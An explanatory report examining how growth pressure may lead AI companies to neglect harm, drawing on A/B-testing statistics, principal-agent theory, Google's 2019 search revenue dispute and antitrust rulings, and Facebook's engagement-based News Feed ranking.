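# Commercial growth and caution in AI companies, compared with social media and search firms

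## How commercial growth is said to crowd out caution

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) face pressure from investors, rivals and costs to gain users, revenue or capability quickly. Critics claim that this growth pressure leads AI companies to neglect the harm their products do. As precedents, they often cite Google, which runs the dominant search engine, and Facebook, the social network whose parent company is now called Meta. Defenders reply that a company with a dangerous or unreliable product loses customers, and that courts can make it pay for the damage.

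Critics argue that growth can crowd out caution even at a company whose managers would never knowingly cause harm. A company counts its users and revenue every day, but serious harm from a digital product is usually rare, may take months to appear, and sometimes falls on people who never used the product. Managers must still decide each week which changes to release, so they rely on the user and revenue figures they have. Over hundreds of these decisions, the product drifts towards whatever raises those figures.

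A company may overlook harm from its product for two reasons. First, the harm may fall on other people and so not enter the company's accounts, which economists call an externality. For instance, a false story on a social network can affect an election for voters who have no account there. Second, the company may not know about the harm. Even harm to its own customers, which may eventually damage its business, can play no part in its decisions if nobody has measured it. A fine or a lawsuit can make the company pay for an externality. Better measurement helps only if the company already has some reason to care about the result.

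### How companies decide what to release

Internet companies watch engagement, meaning how much people use a product, more closely than any other quantity. They measure it by visits, time spent, clicks, replies or return rate. Specialists sometimes use the word more narrowly. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) uses "engagement" only for actions on a single item, such as a click, and calls the choice to come back "retention".

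Companies run A/B tests to find out whether a change raises engagement. An A/B test gives two random groups of users different versions of a product and compares what they do. The textbook *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020) describes a 2012 test of a longer headline for advertisements on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The idea had sat in a backlog for more than six months. When a developer tried it on a random share of users, revenue rose by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, and the measures of user experience did not get significantly worse. Bing runs more than 10,000 experiments a year, and very few have an effect of that size.

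Kohavi, Tang and Xu say the metric that decides a test should be one that staff can measure while the test runs and believe drives the company's long-term goals. That belief can be wrong, as Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) show with an experiment in which a bug gave Bing's users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again to find what they wanted and clicked on more advertisements when the ordinary results were so bad. Bing's executives were using query share and revenue as goals at the time, so a team that cared only about those goals would have had a reason to keep the bug.

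Microsoft's researchers recommended measuring sessions per user instead, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often. They also expected customers with poor results to leave for a competitor over time. They acknowledged that this was an assumption, because the design of a test fixes the number of users in each group.

Before releasing a change, companies also check guardrail metrics, which are measures that must not worsen beyond a set limit. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the practice at Spotify, the music-streaming company. At least one success metric must improve by more than chance would explain, and tests must show that no guardrail metric has fallen by more than a stated margin. The company also looks for significant deterioration in any metric and checks that the experiment was valid.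 In the paper's example, a team wants people to play more minutes of music and uses minutes of podcasts played as its guardrail, so that music does not grow at the expense of podcasts.

That guardrail protects Spotify's business more than it protects the listener, and this is common. Kohavi, Tang and Xu describe a class of "organizational" guardrails meant to protect the business. A guardrail can protect both the business and its users, though. Bing (2013) reported on a change that added links to the page, which raised revenue but worsened the measures of user experience. The team reduced the average number of advertisements until the effect on users was neutral, and the change still brought in tens of millions of dollars a year.

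### A rare harm in an ordinary test

Guardrails work well for a crash or a lost visit, which software logs automatically and which happen often. A rare and serious harm is much harder to guard against. Suppose that a company tests a change on two groups of 100,000 users each, with these results:

| | Old version | New version | Difference | Same change across 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
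| Daily users | 50,000 | 50,500 | 2.2 standard errors | 4 million more daily users |
| Cases of serious harm | 10 | 12 | 0.4 standard errors | 16,000 more people harmed |

A standard error is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce between the groups. For daily users it is about 224 people, so analysts would treat a gain of 500 as real because it exceeds the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors. For the harm it is nearly five cases, and the groups differ by only two. If the change had no effect and the 22 cases fell at random between the two groups, the split would be at least as uneven as twelve to ten about 83% of the time, so the analysts have no grounds for blaming the change. But if the two extra cases reflect a true effect, a company with 800 million users will harm 16,000 more people by releasing the change.

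To have the customary 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 12 cases per 100,000, the company would need a larger test, with about 4.3 million users in each group. A product with 800 million users has enough for that. *Family learning* (2017), a statistics paper on A/B testing, says that companies prefer to involve as few users as possible in each experiment. Companies also run many tests at once. The company's ignorance in the example is therefore partly a choice, and an easy one to make when the effect on growth is already clear.

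Whether the change in the example goes out also depends on the company's rule for harm. It goes out if the rule blocks only changes that have clearly increased harm. If the company instead makes the harm a guardrail in Spotify's sense, it must first show that harm has not risen beyond the margin, and a handful of cases cannot show that. With ten cases in each group, the test could not rule out a 70% rise in harm even if the change were harmless. A strict guardrail on a rare harm would therefore stop nearly every change until the company ran a far larger test.

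Short tests make the problem worse. Cunningham and colleagues found from a workshop with staff of seven large platforms that the tests that decide a launch typically run for one or two weeks. Changes to ranking seldom affect well-being or polarization enough for a typical experiment to detect. Medicine has the same trouble with slow side effects. According to *Statistician expert witnesses in agreement on relative hazards*, an article on medical statistics, researchers would have to follow 30,000 to 50,000 patients and see no case of an adverse event to rule out with confidence that it strikes one patient in 10,000.

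The example also assumes that someone can recognise all 22 cases. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains why this is difficult. The company estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. To catch a useful share of such conversations, its detection system must also flag some harmless ones. If a detector found every true case in the example but also flagged one healthy user in a thousand, the counts in the two groups would be about 110 and 112, and the difference would be even harder to detect.

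The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts OpenAI's percentages to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, based on roughly 800 million weekly users in October 2025. These people show signs of distress, but many would have done so without ChatGPT, and the figures do not measure harm the product caused.

OpenAI addresses this problem by testing the model before release on conversations its staff chose for their difficulty. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated version of GPT-5 complied with the desired behaviour 91% of the time by the company's automated grading, against 77% for the previous version. These tests make rare failures common enough to count, but they cover only failures that somebody has already thought of, and they don't estimate how many people the product harms in use.

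### Rewards for what can be measured

Economists had a theory of this pattern before the consumer internet existed. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied an employer who hires a worker for several tasks, some easier to measure than others. One of their examples is the proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills in the test and stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which no test measured.

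In the model the worker has limited attention to divide, and the employer pays a fixed wage plus a rate for measured output. A higher rate draws effort towards the measured task, and if the tasks compete for attention it draws effort away from the others. Take two tasks, one that the employer can measure exactly and one that the employer cannot measure at all. Where the worker does some of both, the best rate of reward, *a*, is:

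*a* = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The ratio C₁₂ / C₂₂, which comes from the worker's costs of effort, is the amount of unmeasured effort the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. So the employer should pay the value of the measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If an hour of measured work is worth 10 and displaces half an hour of unmeasured work worth 12 an hour, the best rate is 4 an hour.

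Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed payment is the best contract for a job that is worthless if the worker entirely neglects the unmeasured task, even if the worker does not mind risk. In their example, a homeowner can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not the contractor's attention to detail. Any reward for punctuality would lead the contractor to put all effort into it. They assume that people will willingly do some work without a reward for each unit of it, which seems reasonable for most professional staff.

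Holmstrom later applied the idea to corporate scandals. His lecture slides on the Nobel Prize's website list BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico as a case of excessive rewards for output at the expense of safety (Holmstrom, 2018). A product team whose bonuses depend on daily users is in much the same position as the teacher, because safety, like a subject left off the test, doesn't affect those bonuses.

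In the model, an employer can also address the problem by splitting the work, giving the measurable tasks to one person with strong rewards and the rest to another on steadier pay, or by forbidding certain activities. A separate safety team on fixed salaries, with the power to block a release, would follow the same logic. But the model assumes that the employer wants the unmeasured work done. Where the harm is an externality, the owners may have no stake in preventing it, and redesigning their employees' contracts will not give them one. The result is also a theorem about incentives, so separate evidence is needed to establish whether a particular company rewarded its staff in this way.

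### The comparison between AI and social media

Several writers have argued that AI companies will repeat the history of social media. The best-known version is an essay from early 2024 by Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist. Schneier and Sanders, in *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, name five attributes through which social media harmed society and which they believe AI shares:

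- **Advertising.** Users were accustomed to free services, so social networks sold advertisements, and this led them to put engagement first. AI companies will come under pressure to place advertisements in conversations, where users may struggle to tell a good answer from a paid one.
- **Surveillance.** Advertisers pay more for precise targeting, which rewards a company for collecting personal data. A personal assistant needs even more intimate knowledge of its user than a search engine or an email provider does.
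- **Virality.** Social networks gain from showing people what they are most likely to click on and share, which often means outrage. Generative AI makes such material cheap to produce in any quantity.
- **Lock-in.** People stay on a network because their friends and photographs are there. An assistant that has learned a user's life would be just as hard to leave, and a company can treat customers worse when they cannot easily go elsewhere.
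- **Monopolization.** A few companies come to dominate, and then take more and more value from their users and business customers.

Schneier and Sanders say these attributes can do good as well as harm. Their remedies include limits on advertising by AI providers, rules that let users move their data, stronger antitrust enforcement, and AI tools built by government.

The comparison with social media is weakest on virality, since a conversation with a chatbot is private and does not spread by itself. The essay's argument there is mostly about what AI will do to social media. Advertising and lock-in bear more directly on growth pressure. Advertising gives a company a reason to maximise engagement, and lock-in makes it harder for customers to leave, which is their main defence. ChatGPT carried no advertisements when the essay appeared, so the essay's point about advertising was a forecast.

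The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) reaches a similar view through a different argument. In *Generative AI as Digital Media*, he treats chatbots as the next step after search engines and social networks, with the same tendency to put engagement and revenue before public welfare. He objects to laws that concentrate on measurable risks because they miss slower effects on public debate. Critics make a similar complaint about companies.

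Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, searched 9,439 papers on generative AI from five large companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation or medical use. The researchers attribute this gap largely to commercial incentives, since the firms that hold the data on how people use AI have the most to lose from publishing bad news. But the share was only 6% at the universities, which do not sell chatbots. The count also relies on keywords in the titles and abstracts of published papers, so it omits whatever the companies study in private. The study is better evidence that outsiders know little about harm in everyday use than that profit is the reason.

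### The case against

AI companies earn much of their revenue from subscriptions and from businesses that pay to use their models, which weakens the analogy with Facebook. A social network can sell more advertisements when people spend longer on it, but a chatbot subscriber on a flat monthly plan who does the same uses more computing power without bringing in more revenue. Business customers may also pay for reliability, because a wrong answer in a contract or a computer program costs them money directly.

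Companies that sell subscriptions still have some interest in engagement. Kohavi, Tang and Xu note that heavy users of Microsoft's Office 365 are less likely to cancel, though they give the example as a warning against inferring causation from correlation. Business customers care about errors that hurt their business and have less reason to pay to protect strangers.

Care can also be profitable, even for companies funded by advertising. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer adjustments for quality. After one month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more views of posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, viewing time fell by 0.5% after three weeks, then recovered and grew within three months. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024), a theoretical paper,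 finds that once content creators adapt their behaviour, a platform that optimises for engagement can serve its users worse than random recommendations would, and it ends up with less engagement than a platform that optimises for quality.

These findings support both sides. They suggest that a patient company has a commercial reason to look after its users, but also that a two-week test would have misled Facebook and YouTube. The findings concern clickbait and junk, which people come to dislike. The market gives much weaker protection against harms that users enjoy or never notice, or that happen to somebody else. In May 2026 OpenAI reported on a feature that helps ChatGPT recognise danger building up over a long conversation. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without it. The safeguard evidently did little to reduce user satisfaction, but a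 company that followed user preference alone would have had no reason to build it.

Liability can give a company a reason for caution when its customers do not, because a company that expects to pay damages has a motive to prevent further injuries. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* reports that a California court has coordinated mental-health cases over ChatGPT into a single proceeding. Concern for reputation also encourages caution when the public can trace a harm to a product. But detailed records of how a product behaves can become evidence against its maker, and Strauss and colleagues argue that this discourages companies from sharing them. They propose legal protection for firms that open their records to researchers. Race pressure, the incentive to cut precautions because a rival may otherwise get ahead, can also outweigh a company's longer-term interest in its reputation.

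The last objection is that caution also does harm. In the example above, blocking the change would spare 16,000 people but would also keep the product from 4 million others each day, or 250 for every person spared. That loss is serious if the product gives medical advice to people who cannot see a doctor, but very small if it is a slightly more absorbing game. False alarms also harm people, such as a novelist who asks about suicide for a plot and is referred to a crisis line. Releasing a product despite some risk therefore does not show that a company neglects harm. The company may have judged that the benefits outweigh the harm, though it is a poor judge when it collects revenue from the benefits and other people bear the harm.

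General arguments cannot show how these forces balance at a given company, so each case needs answers to the same five questions. What growth pressure was the company under? Who warned of harm, and when? What did it then decide? How good is the evidence that the harm happened and that the product caused it? And what constrained the company, whether a court, a law, its own promises or the threat of losing customers? The order of events matters because a company that had no warning may have been ignorant rather than negligent. The evidence of harm must be judged separately from neglect, because a company can ignore a warning that later proves mistaken, or take every reasonable precaution and still hurt people.

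## Google Search: advertising, quality and antitrust

Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, warned about advertising in search engines before they started the company. In 1998 they were doctoral students at Stanford University with a prototype that indexed 24 million web pages. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* described how it worked and included an appendix on advertising, which Battelle (2007) later reprinted in *For What It's Worth*. They wrote that advertising paid for most commercial search engines and that its goals "do not always correspond to providing quality search to users". As an example, they noted that one of the prototype's top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers. An engine that sold advertisements to phone companies would have trouble defending that result to them. Brin and Page expected engines funded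 by advertising to favour advertisers over users. They also noticed that the better a search engine is, the fewer advertisements its users need.

Google began selling advertisements in 2000, and by 2021 they brought in more than $146 billion a year. Advertisers bid to appear when someone searches for particular words and generally pay when that person clicks. Searching is free, so Google's income depends on how many searches people make and how much it earns from each.

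Google kept its search and advertising teams apart to contain the conflict. Ben Gomes, who ran search until 2020, testified that advertisers could not improve their place in the ordinary results, however much they spent (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023). Advertisements and ordinary results still appeared on the same page, and Google at some point raised the maximum number of advertisements above the results from three to four. Search staff also had no revenue targets, but this freedom came under pressure in 2019.

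### The code yellow of 2019

On 1 February 2019 Google's finance staff asked the search team to find about three million more daily desktop users, two million in the United States and one million in Germany. Gomes, Fox and Thakur argued about this and similar requests by email for the next five days (*Getting ridiculous*, 2019). Shashi Thakur, a senior search engineer, refused to commit to the target because he had no way to make the product add a set number of users. He recalled that the founders had separated search from advertising for a good reason.

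Nick Fox, Google Search's head of product, compared Google to a factory in which the advertising team set the price of each widget and the search team controlled the quantity. He thought the advertising team felt that the search team was doing too little to increase quantity. Fox preferred the search team's approach. He wrote that the advertising team's methods had produced strong revenue growth but also two and a half screens of advertisements on mobile searches.

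Jerry Dischler, an advertising executive, declared a "code yellow", Google's term for a problem that needs urgent attention, in an email on 5 February. In the email, included in Fisher and Dischler's *Search revenue code yellow* (2019), he warned that search revenue would probably end the quarter well short of its target. The number of searches was growing more slowly than forecast, some changes meant to raise revenue were late, and advertisers in a few industries were spending less. Dischler wanted the search and Chrome teams to find out why searches were below forecast. He also asked the recipients to keep the message to themselves, because Google prided itself on not asking its teams to worry about revenue.

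That evening Fox wondered whether such requests were "our new reality". Gomes replied early the next morning that "we are getting too close to the money" and that he worried growth was all they were thinking about. He was willing to have his staff investigate lost searches but not help recover lost revenue, though he said he could be persuaded either way.

The advertising team ended the code yellow in its seventh week. Prabhakar Raghavan, who then ran advertising, credited "heroic" work on revenue per thousand searches. But he told Gomes that searches themselves were still weak and that the annual plan would need "drastic steps on the query side".

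Gomes drafted an annoyed reply on 23 March, which he does not believe he sent. He wrote that so many of his staff were already on growth projects, most of them in fact, that he worried about research. He added that his team could easily raise the number of searches in the short term in ways that hurt users, such as turning off spelling correction. He thought that judging new features by the number of searches would do subtle damage even if the company ruled out such tricks. Microsoft had already seen how this could happen when a bug spoiled Bing's results.

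By late April the dispute had reached Chrome, Google's web browser. Seven months earlier the Chrome team had changed the address bar in ways that were better for users but led to fewer searches. In the thread *Important SQV Update* (Dischler, 2019), Anil Sabharwal, who ran Chrome, resisted a request to reverse the changes and offered other ways to raise searches. Dischler pressed him on 3 May, writing that without more searches the sales staff would miss their quota for a second quarter in a row and the share price would suffer. He asked how badly they all wanted to meet their targets, and whether they should reconsider reversing the changes.

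The thread ends with Dischler's question, so it does not show whether the Chrome team gave way. But Sabharwal had already conceded that, in hindsight, his team would probably have held back the address-bar changes, even though they were an improvement for users, until other launches could make up for the lost searches.

Google changed the measure that Gomes disliked. The search and advertising teams agreed to count "semantic user needs", which group similar searches made in one visit. Someone who types "costume" and then "Halloween costume" has made two searches but has one need. If a million people each take 1.5 searches to find something and a better ranking cuts that to 1.2, the number of searches falls by 300,000, but the count of needs stays at a million. Helping people find things in fewer searches therefore no longer lowered the measure. Gomes acknowledged to the U.S. District Court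 for the District of Columbia that the new measure did not directly show whether people found what they wanted.

The search and advertising teams also grew closer. Slides from April 2019, in Google's *2019 Commercial OKR* (2019), call for "church/state separation" between search ranking and advertising and describe revenue as "a motivator, not a decider". But they also describe a project in which the two teams would work together from the start on new features for commercial searches, so that the features would earn money sooner. In 2020 Raghavan replaced Gomes as head of search while remaining responsible for advertising.

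### Whether search got worse

In a 2024 essay, "The Man Who Killed Google Search", the technology writer Ed Zitron drew on these emails to suggest that Google had responded to the code yellow by loosening its defences against spam in a March 2019 update to its ranking system. Google called this baseless speculation. It said that the update was meant to improve results and that its advertising systems do not affect unpaid results.

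Zitron's *In Response To Google* defended the suggestion with data from Sistrix, which tracks search rankings. Of the sites that gained from the March update, 75% had lost ground in updates during 2018. This is consistent with a deliberate reversal, but also with Google correcting earlier mistakes, since sites it had wrongly demoted would be the first to recover. Zitron also pointed to Dischler's use of the word "rollback". In the emails, however, the rollback concerned Chrome's address bar, and most mentions of "ranking" concerned the order of suggestions there. Zitron later described the loosening of spam defences as a hypothesis in *Requiem for Raghavan*.

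Google's denial is narrower than it sounds. Advertisements can push the ordinary results down the screen even if the advertising system doesn't change their order, as one critic objected in replies collected by Search Engine Roundtable. The emails also concern pressure from advertising executives, which could affect search without involving any advertising software. Gomes answered that point better in his testimony, saying that he would never have considered the tricks in his draft, that the advertising team also wanted users for the long run, and that his team could increase searches only by doing a better job.

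Complaints about the results were common by then. Confino (2024), in *It’s the worst quality results on Google I’ve seen*, reported one search professional's view that spam, some of it written by AI, was overwhelming the system. The best-known independent measurement, *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024) by the computer scientists Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, tracked 7,392 searches for product reviews on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Most of the results carried affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when a reader buys something, although only a small share of the web's product reviews carry them. Pages that relied more on these links tended to have simpler text.

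The study began years after the code yellow, so it cannot show whether results were better beforehand. All three search engines had the problem, which suggests that spammers were more to blame than any decision at Google. Product reviews are also an unusually attractive target for spam, so the findings may not apply to other searches. A proper test of Zitron's charge would compare ratings of Google's results from before and after March 2019, which probably only Google has.

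Search quality can also decline for reasons largely unrelated to money. In December 2018, before the code yellow, Vint Cerf, an inventor of the internet's basic protocols who worked at Google, complained to Gomes that the search engine seemed to be losing old material. Gomes replied that Google was ahead of Bing by Google's own measures, but that its push for fresh results might have made them somewhat less relevant.

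### The monopoly ruling and the quality study

These emails became public because the US Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in 2020. On 5 August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta held that Google had unlawfully monopolised the markets for general search and for the text advertisements beside the results (Congressional Research Service, *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search*, 2024). US antitrust law allows a company to have a monopoly, but not to gain or keep one by shutting out rivals. Google had shut out rivals through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers, for which it paid $26.3 billion in 2021.

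Mehta was struck by the testimony of Sridhar Ramaswamy, a former head of Google's advertising business who had founded Neeva, a rival search engine that failed. Mehta asked him why Google paid so much if it already had the best product. Ramaswamy answered that the payments "freeze the ecosystem in place" and give phone and browser companies a strong incentive to do nothing, AdExchanger reported.

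To decide whether Google had monopoly power, Mehta considered its share of searches, which was close to 90%, and the barriers facing new rivals. He also considered a 2020 study in which Google found that it could make search significantly worse without losing revenue. The court's reasons also included Google's admission that it changed its product without concern that users might go elsewhere, according to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*.

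Courts usually recognise monopoly power by a company's ability to raise prices without losing its customers. Search is free to users, so Mehta applied the same test to quality. In a competitive market, a search engine that got worse would lose users to its rivals, and then lose the advertisers who wanted to reach them. If its revenue holds up, users probably have no alternative or don't switch to one.

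Revenue is an imperfect guide to monopoly power. Bing had only a small share of the market in 2012, yet its revenue rose when a bug made its search results worse. A short test could therefore give the same result at a company with no monopoly. The study is useful evidence because its result is consistent with Google's market share, its pricing and its own admission.

The study also concerned what Google could do. Mehta did not find that Google had made search worse on purpose, and he described its search engine as the best in the industry. The harm he found was largely to advertisers. According to extracts from his opinion in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, Google charged them more than a competitive price. It also gave them less information about which searches had triggered their advertisements, and stopped letting them opt out of appearing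 for searches that only resembled the words they had chosen. Brin and Page had expected a search engine to favour its advertisers, but once Google had a monopoly, it could take advantage of advertisers too.

The claim closest to their warning was that Google favoured its own services in the results, at the expense of specialist sites. Several states made this claim, but Mehta dismissed it before trial, a decision that ICLE's *A Critical Analysis of the Google Search Antitrust Decision* supports.

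### What the courts changed

Mehta announced his remedies on 2 September 2025 in *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025). He noted that Google had controlled the main routes to users for more than a decade, but he refused to make the company sell Chrome or its Android phone software. Google may no longer sign exclusive contracts for search, and it must share some of its search data with competitors. It can still pay to be the default, but a later final judgment limits such deals to one year at a time. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, denounced the decision as proof that antitrust could not be left to the courts alone. Both sides appealed parts of the ruling, according to the encyclopedia article *United States v. Google LLC (2020)*, so a higher court could still change the terms.

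The case moved slowly. The parties spent more than two years exchanging evidence before a nine-week trial in the autumn of 2023 (Simpson Thacher, 2024). The remedies came two years after the trial and more than six and a half years after the code yellow. By then Raghavan had left the job, and Fox, who had once asked whether the revenue requests were permanent, was in charge of both search and advertising.

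European regulators acted earlier, but not much faster. The European Commission opened an investigation in 2010 and in 2017 fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own shopping service above rival services in search results, the kind of claim that Mehta dismissed. The EU's highest court did not uphold the fine until 2024. In a second case, over Android, the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018, which a European court later reduced to about €4.1 billion. To comply with the Commission's decision, Google began showing users of new Android phones a screen where they could choose their search engine.

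Google's response to that screen is some of the best evidence that competition can improve search. In July 2019 its staff modelled how much revenue the screen might cost the company and prepared a plan titled "Go Big in Europe". The plan included advertising campaigns and better search features in France and Germany, such as video highlights of football matches. Gomes told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that it only sped up work that would probably have happened anyway, and that it was small for a team with thousands of engineers. Even by his account, the threat of losing users led Google to make the improvements sooner.

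The American remedies depend on a longer chain of events. Phone and browser companies must first use their new freedom to promote other search engines. Users must then try those engines and stay with them, and the engines must use the extra users and Google's data to improve their results. Only then would Google risk losing money by letting its quality slip. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues tested part of this chain in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025). When they made Google users choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. But when they paid people to use Bing for two weeks, a third of them chose to keep it. A choice screen alone may therefore do little, but changing the default could do more because it gives people experience of a rival.

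A court could not easily have addressed the conflict between advertising and search quality more directly. Antitrust law protects competition, but it does not entitle users to good search results or forbid a company to set its search team a growth target. Nothing in the code yellow emails was an offence in itself. More competition would not remove the conflict either, because a rival funded by advertising has the same reasons to want more searches and clicks.

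### Pressure from chatbots

ChatGPT put Google under pressure sooner than the courts did. Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and in May 2024 the company began to place AI-written answers above its search results for users across the United States. In May 2025 Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified in the remedies hearings that searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time the month before, and he attributed the fall to AI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost more than 7% of its market value that day. Google replied that its total searches were still growing, and its search revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was 15% higher than a year earlier.

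Those changes did not always make search better. A company rushing to match a rival can neglect quality, as a secure monopolist can. Days after the AI answers launched, users found one that recommended putting glue on pizza, and Google had to restrict the feature.

Mehta wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case, and he cited the new competition from chatbots as a reason for restraint in the remedies. But he also extended the ban on exclusive contracts to Google's chatbot, Gemini, so that the company could not buy the same position in the chatbot market. Whether this will be better for users depends partly on how the newcomers make money, and OpenAI has since started selling advertisements in ChatGPT.

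## Facebook's News Feed: ranking by engagement

Google executives argued over how much a revenue target should influence the search team, whereas Facebook built its growth measure into its product. In January 2018 it began to order the posts in News Feed, the stream users see when they open the site, largely by how much response it expected each post to provoke. People spent most of their time on Facebook in News Feed, and advertisers seeking their attention supplied nearly all of the company's $86 billion in revenue in 2020.

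The change came after comments, likes and reshares fell through 2017. Users had also been writing fewer posts of their own for years. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) draws on internal documents to report that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. In public, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, instead cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for people than talking to friends and family, and he said he expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall. Both motives may have been real. In a training video, one employee spoke of an "ethical duty" to users and also said that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

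### How the feed scored a post

Facebook called its new goal "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and measured it by giving points to each kind of response. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* takes the points from an internal note of December 2017. A like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry" was worth 5, and so was a reshare without added text. A "significant" comment, meaning one with at least about five different words, was worth 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure based on how close the people involved were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

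To rank posts, the system predicts how each user will respond to them, using what Meta describes as thousands of signals. In simplified form, a post's score is:

score = sum of (points for a response × chance of that response × closeness)

Suppose the system must choose between a friend's photograph of a new baby and another friend's angry post about a local politician. For every 1,000 times it shows each post, it expects these responses, all from friends, whose points count in full:

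| Response | Points each | Baby photograph | Its points | Angry post | Its points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 200 | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| "Love" or "angry" reactions | 5 | 10 | 50 | 30 | 150 |
| Reshares without text | 5 | 1 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 4 | 120 | 25 | 750 |
| Total | | 215 | 375 | 95 | 1,020 |

The angry post gets fewer than half as many responses as the photograph but scores nearly three times as high, so it appears first. A comment earned the same 30 points whether it congratulated someone or insulted them. The closeness figures gave some protection against angry posts. If the responses to the angry post all came from strangers, its score would fall to 306 and the photograph would appear first, but if they came from members of the same group, it would score 510 and still appear first.

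Much of the later publicity was about the "angry" emoji, as in Merrill and Oremus (2021), *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. The Cato Institute objected that "love" carried the same weight and that people used it 25 to 30 times as often. Facebook cut the value of "angry" to 1.5 points and then, in autumn 2020, to zero. After the last cut, the post in the example would still score 870, because nearly three-quarters of its points came from comments.

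Before the launch, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which responses they found meaningful, and a spokeswoman told Metz that it had tested three strengths of the new scale. But staff had put together the first version in little more than a month. According to the internal note, the survey asked people about the feedback they gave and received, and a critic told Metz that it did not seem to cover the content of the posts and comments. The survey could easily have missed a rise in angry posts.

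The change eased the growth problem. According to Hagey and Horwitz, tests in August 2018 found that comments were falling more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved, though time on the site had declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Metz cites a later internal note that credits the change with increasing both revenue and time spent looking at News Feed.

### The warnings and the proposed fixes

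Soon after Facebook made emoji reactions worth five likes in its points system in 2017, an employee warned that controversial posts might crowd out agreeable ones, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. In the summer of 2018, many users told the company in surveys that their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded his most divisive articles. Facebook's researchers checked and found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks. They found the same pattern for 13 other popular publishers and sites.

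In April 2019 Facebook researchers reported complaints from political parties in Europe. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that the ranking change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties said they could not escape a cycle of negative campaigning. These accounts are weaker evidence than the click data, since a party that attacks its opponents has an interest in blaming Facebook, and BuzzFeed had lost traffic because of the new ranking. But Facebook did not need proof to investigate further, and its data scientists took the complaints seriously.

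They proposed to weaken the part of the formula that favoured posts likely to be reshared in long chains. Early tests on posts about politics and health reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in the spring of 2020. It also made changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the fix to other content. She told colleagues that he was open to testing it, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact," referring to the metric Facebook had set up to measure users' well-being.

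Staff faced a similar limit later that year. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, describe experiments in which Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to rate widely seen posts as "bad". Staff trained a model to predict which posts users would rate this way, then moved those posts down the feed. People saw less objectionable material, but they also opened Facebook less often. In a second experiment, staff demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. More of the objectionable posts remained in people's feeds, but visits did not fall, and Facebook approved this version.

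Microsoft's researchers had recommended judging Bing by how often people came back, but at Facebook a similar measure counted against a change that demoted posts users thought were harmful. People may keep visiting a site they think is bad for the world, so counting visits is a poor substitute for asking people what they think of it. Facebook's spokesman said the company never made a decision about News Feed solely because of time spent. That may be true, but in its summary of the experiment, the team gave the fall in visits as its reason for trying another approach.

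Facebook also refused fixes for reasons other than growth. Two people told Roose and colleagues that policy executives blocked a plan to notify users who had interacted with false news, because most of the notices would have gone to people who shared stories from right-wing sites. Guy Rosen, who ran the division responsible for cleaning up the platform, disputed this and said the tool had not worked as well as hoped. Days after the November 2020 election, Facebook made an emergency change that gave more weight to a secret score for the quality of news publishers. Some employees asked to keep the "nicer news feed", but Rosen said the company had never planned to make the change permanent.

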